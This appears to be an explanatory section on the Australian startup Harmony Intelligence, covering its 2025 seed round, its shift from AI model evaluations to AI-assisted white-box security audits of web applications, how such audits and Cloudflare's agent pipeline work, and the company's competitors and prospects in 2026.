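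## Funding and the move to security products

In March 2025 Harmony announced that it had raised US$3 million in seed funding, which it planned to spend on AI tools that defend computer systems. By about the end of that year it was advertising security reviews of web applications, and its main description of itself no longer mentioned testing AI models.

### The seed round

Airtree led the round, and more than 30 other investors joined. In its press release, Harmony Intelligence named three of them: the investment firms First Row Partners and Maxwell Capital, and Eric Ries, author of the business book *The Lean Startup*. FinTech Global's *AI cybersecurity startup Harmony Intelligence secures $3m seed round* (2025) also lists the chief executive of the AI company Adept AI, a former chief technology officer of Plaid, and the head of global AI policy at the design software company Canva. The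 Plaid investor is probably Jean-Denis Greze, whom the funding database VCBacked lists as a backer. Adept's chief executive, Zach Brock, who had a financial stake in Harmony, praised its "automated penetration testing platform" in The Australian.

The Australian reported Harmony's value as "more than $10m" in an interview that Stockhead reprinted. The newspaper writes American dollars as "$US", so it almost certainly meant Australian dollars. A$10 million is about US$6.3 million at the exchange rate in the same article. Harmony was probably worth a good deal more than that. At a valuation of exactly A$10 million including the new money, the A$4.76 million it raised would have bought nearly half the company, and seed investors usually take much less. If the valuation excluded the new money, they would still have got about a third.

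The deal predated its announcement. Kalkine Media's *Australian AI cybersecurity assistant draws significant investment interest* (2025) mentioned a successful round on 26 February, and Airtree dates its investment to 2024.

There is no sign that Harmony went through Y Combinator, the American programme that funds and trains startups. A search of the programme's directory of more than 5,000 companies finds no page for Harmony (Y Combinator, 2026), and the funding announcements do not mention the programme.

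It is unclear whether the Australian venture capital firm Main Sequence invested in Harmony. The firm lists Harmony on its jobs board but doesn't appear in any public list of Harmony's investors, though it could be one of the many unnamed backers. The science agency CSIRO founded Main Sequence in 2017 to back companies connected to publicly funded research, and Harmony has no obvious connection of that kind.

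No grant from before the seed round appears to be public. In October 2024, Pour counted a "research grant maker" among Harmony's partners, but he did not say whether or how it paid for the work. There is no evidence of a later round. The databases VCBacked and Fundable both give the total raised as $3 million, though such databases often miss money that a company doesn't announce. Preqin lists Hustle Fund, Geek Ventures and Ganas Ventures as investors in the unrelated American firm also named Harmony Intelligence.

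### From evaluations to security audits

The change of business is clearest in how Harmony and its founders described the company over time, though some of the descriptions can only be dated approximately. The funding site Founder Lodge showed Pour's profile beside funding rounds from 30 May 2025, so the profile was probably current around then. The security firm Gridinsoft copied the title of Harmony's website when the web address was 763 days old. If Pour registered the address when he started the company in autumn 2023, the copy dates from late 2025. The most recent description comes from CyberSecTools, a directory of security products.

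| Date | Where | Description |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pour's talk | "focused exclusively on catastrophic risk evals, red-teaming and audit" |
| March 2025 | Press release | "cutting-edge defensive AI products", alongside testing AI systems for labs, companies and governments |
| About May 2025 | Pour's profile | "a defensive AI company", still inviting work on "cyber evals" |
| Probably late 2025 | Company website | "AI-Powered Security Review for Web Apps & APIs" |
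| 2026 | CyberSecTools | "AI-powered, human-verified application security audits" |

The API mentioned in the last two product descriptions is an interface through which programs exchange data. An undated Harmony Intelligence job advert, *Full-Stack Engineer*, fits the later descriptions. The new engineer would build "AI-powered cybersecurity products and autonomous agents", and the advert does not mention evaluating models.

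Harmony has explained why it works on cybersecurity, but not why it stopped presenting itself as an evaluator. The company argues in its recruitment text that AI is causing a "tectonic shift" in cybersecurity, and that humanity's future cannot be safe unless people and organisations stay protected from cyberattacks. Pour told The Australian that the world would need many new tools and institutions as threats changed faster, and described cybersecurity "as the first part" of the problem.

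Money was probably a reason too. After a year, Harmony had worked with only four clients on evaluations, and Pour complained that the labs had too little incentive to get their models tested. Few organisations build frontier models, whereas any company with a web application might buy a security audit. Venture capitalists also want a chance of very large returns, which would be hard to get from a handful of labs and governments.

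If its date is right, Airtree agreed to invest either before Pour's October talk or within ten weeks after it. The founders may have been planning security products while Pour was still describing the company as only an evaluator. But Airtree also says Harmony was founded in 2024, which is probably too late, so its dates are only a rough guide.

### How the audit works

The product also changed. In early 2025 Pour described software that would act as an ethical hacker, running constantly and finding new security holes within minutes. It was then at the "design partner stage", when early customers help shape an unfinished product, and he hoped to release it within six months.

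CyberSecTools describes something closer to a service, in which Harmony carries out the audit and the customer does not have to learn a new tool. It is unclear whether the continuous version ever went on sale. Preqin's profile describes a subscription product that also writes fixes and helps IT staff with routine tasks, but the profile seems to be partly guesswork.

The audit is "white-box", meaning the customer lets the auditor see the source code. An AI agent built on a large language model first examines the code, the infrastructure it runs on and the business it serves. It then lists possible flaws, ranked by how much they matter to that customer. Harmony's security experts check the list before the customer sees it. The agent can handle all major programming languages, and Harmony says it does not train on customers' code.

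An invented example shows why the agent needs more than the code to rank a flaw. An online shop gives every order its own web page, with the order number in the address. The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the order is theirs, so anyone with an account can read other people's orders by changing the number. The agent can spot the missing check in the code, and it can learn from the infrastructure whether the page is open to the internet or only to staff. If it also knows that orders contain home addresses, it can put the flaw near the top of the list. A human expert might then confirm the flaw with two test accounts.

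A conventional automatic scanner would probably miss this. Scanners mostly look for known patterns, such as text from a user going straight into a database command, and the shop's code looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that orders are private. AI tools seem much better at finding such flaws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reports that its AI tool is "very effective" at finding them.

A penetration tester working from outside could also find the flaw, but only by trial and error, without seeing the code. Time is the main limit. The startup Veria Labs says human testers typically get 5 to 10 days, charge $250 to $300 an hour and cover only 5 to 10 features of an application. With eight-hour days, that comes to $10,000 to $24,000 per tester. Veria sells an AI alternative, so it has reason to make human testing look poor. Unlike reading code, a successful attack from outside proves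 that the flaw is real and that no other defence blocks it.

Harmony has not published how its agent works internally. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, has published more about a system it built for itself. The first version worked like this:

1. Three agents study the software in parallel and write a description of how it fits together.
2. Separate "hunter" agents each try to break the code with one class of attack.
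3. Other agents try to disprove each finding.
4. The system writes up the findings that survive, and a simple program checks that the results file has the right format.
5. A fresh agent checks every finding against the source code again.

Harmony has people check the flaws its agent proposes, which should reduce false alarms but does much less about flaws the agent misses. Suppose an application has 15 real flaws, and the agent proposes 50, of which 10 are real. Perfect reviewers would reject all 40 false alarms, but the report would still lack five of the real flaws. The reviewers could find those only by searching for themselves, which takes the time the agent was supposed to save.

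Harmony does not appear to have named a customer, disclosed a flaw that its agent found or published an accuracy figure, so nobody outside the company can yet say how well its audits do on either count. Pour's own rules for evaluations would call for a human baseline, such as the number of flaws that good penetration testers find in the same applications.

### Pour's forecast about AI attackers

Pour told The Australian that Harmony was preparing for AI systems "as good as the world's best cyber attackers". He thought they could do in minutes what had taken a human researcher hours, days or weeks. This was a bold basis for a business in early 2025, but companies' use of frontier models since then partly supports it.

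*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) describes how Okta, which sells login software, spent several months looking for flaws in its own products. Okta got access to GPT 5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview through programmes run by OpenAI and Anthropic. It used the models to scan millions of lines of code in several programming languages, far more than a few human testers could read closely in that time.

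Okta's work does not prove that AI matches the best human attackers. Okta could show the models its own source code, which an outside attacker often cannot get. An attacker must also exploit a flaw after finding it, and avoid being noticed. But Pour's warning doesn't depend on AI matching the best attackers, because a much weaker one can still break into a company with poor defences.

### Competition

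The same progress has made Harmony's product easier to copy. Large companies can now get powerful models directly from the labs and use them to search their own code, as Okta did. Cloudflare built its own system and concluded that "the real value lives in the prompts themselves". If that is generally true, a small company's advantage could be hard to protect, because competitors can write good prompts too. GitHub has released its tool as open source, although it warns that results can differ between runs.

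Established software companies are also selling such tools. Harness, which makes products for software developers, launched AI security agents in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. It sells them alongside virtual patching, which blocks attacks on a known flaw until someone fixes the code. Harness had bought one security company and merged with another. It raised $240 million in its last funding round, 80 times as much as Harmony raised in its seed round.

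Harmony also has many small rivals. In May 2026 Y Combinator listed 103 security startups, including some that secure AI agents rather than search for flaws in code. Dam Secure, which is in the same city as Harmony, raised US$4 million in January to manage the security risks of AI coding tools, according to Startup Daily's *Paladin backs AI security startup Dam Secure’s $6.1 million Seed round* (2026).

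Harmony's best potential customers are probably companies that have valuable software but don't have a security team like Okta's. These companies could run a free tool themselves, but they would still need someone to judge its findings. Harmony's human experts can do this, but relying on them makes the service harder to expand than pure software.

### The company in late 2026

Harmony still appears to be in business and very small. Built In lists five employees, and Fundable gives an undated range of one to ten. According to CyberSecTools, the company's leaders have worked at Culture Amp and Disney. Neither company appears in the founders' known careers, so the leadership may have grown.

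A team of this size could have lasted until now on the seed money alone, so the lack of a second round doesn't show that the company is in trouble. The job advert offers engineers US$150,000 to US$250,000 in the United States and A$150,000 to A$250,000 in Australia. If all five employees earned salaries in those ranges, the US$3 million would cover their pay for about two and a half to six years, before other costs and any income from customers.

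Harmony probably no longer sells evaluations of AI models as a regular business. VCBacked still describes it as a company that assesses AI systems, but that description may well date from the 2025 announcement. Harmony has not announced that it has stopped, and it could still take occasional private contracts.

The founders can reasonably argue that the new work serves their original purpose. Cyberattacks were among the dangers Harmony set out to measure, and an audit can lead directly to a repair, whereas an evaluation helps only if a lab or government acts on it. The argument is weaker now that so many others do the same work, because most of Harmony's customers could find another AI security audit if it closed.

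Independent testers of frontier models are scarcer than cybersecurity companies, so Harmony's move probably hurt AI testing more than it helped cybersecurity. The loss was small worldwide because Harmony had only about four engineers and larger evaluators such as METR remained. It matters more in Australia, where the government named only five organisations as sources of expertise for its joint testing exercises and now plans to require independent evaluation of the most advanced models.
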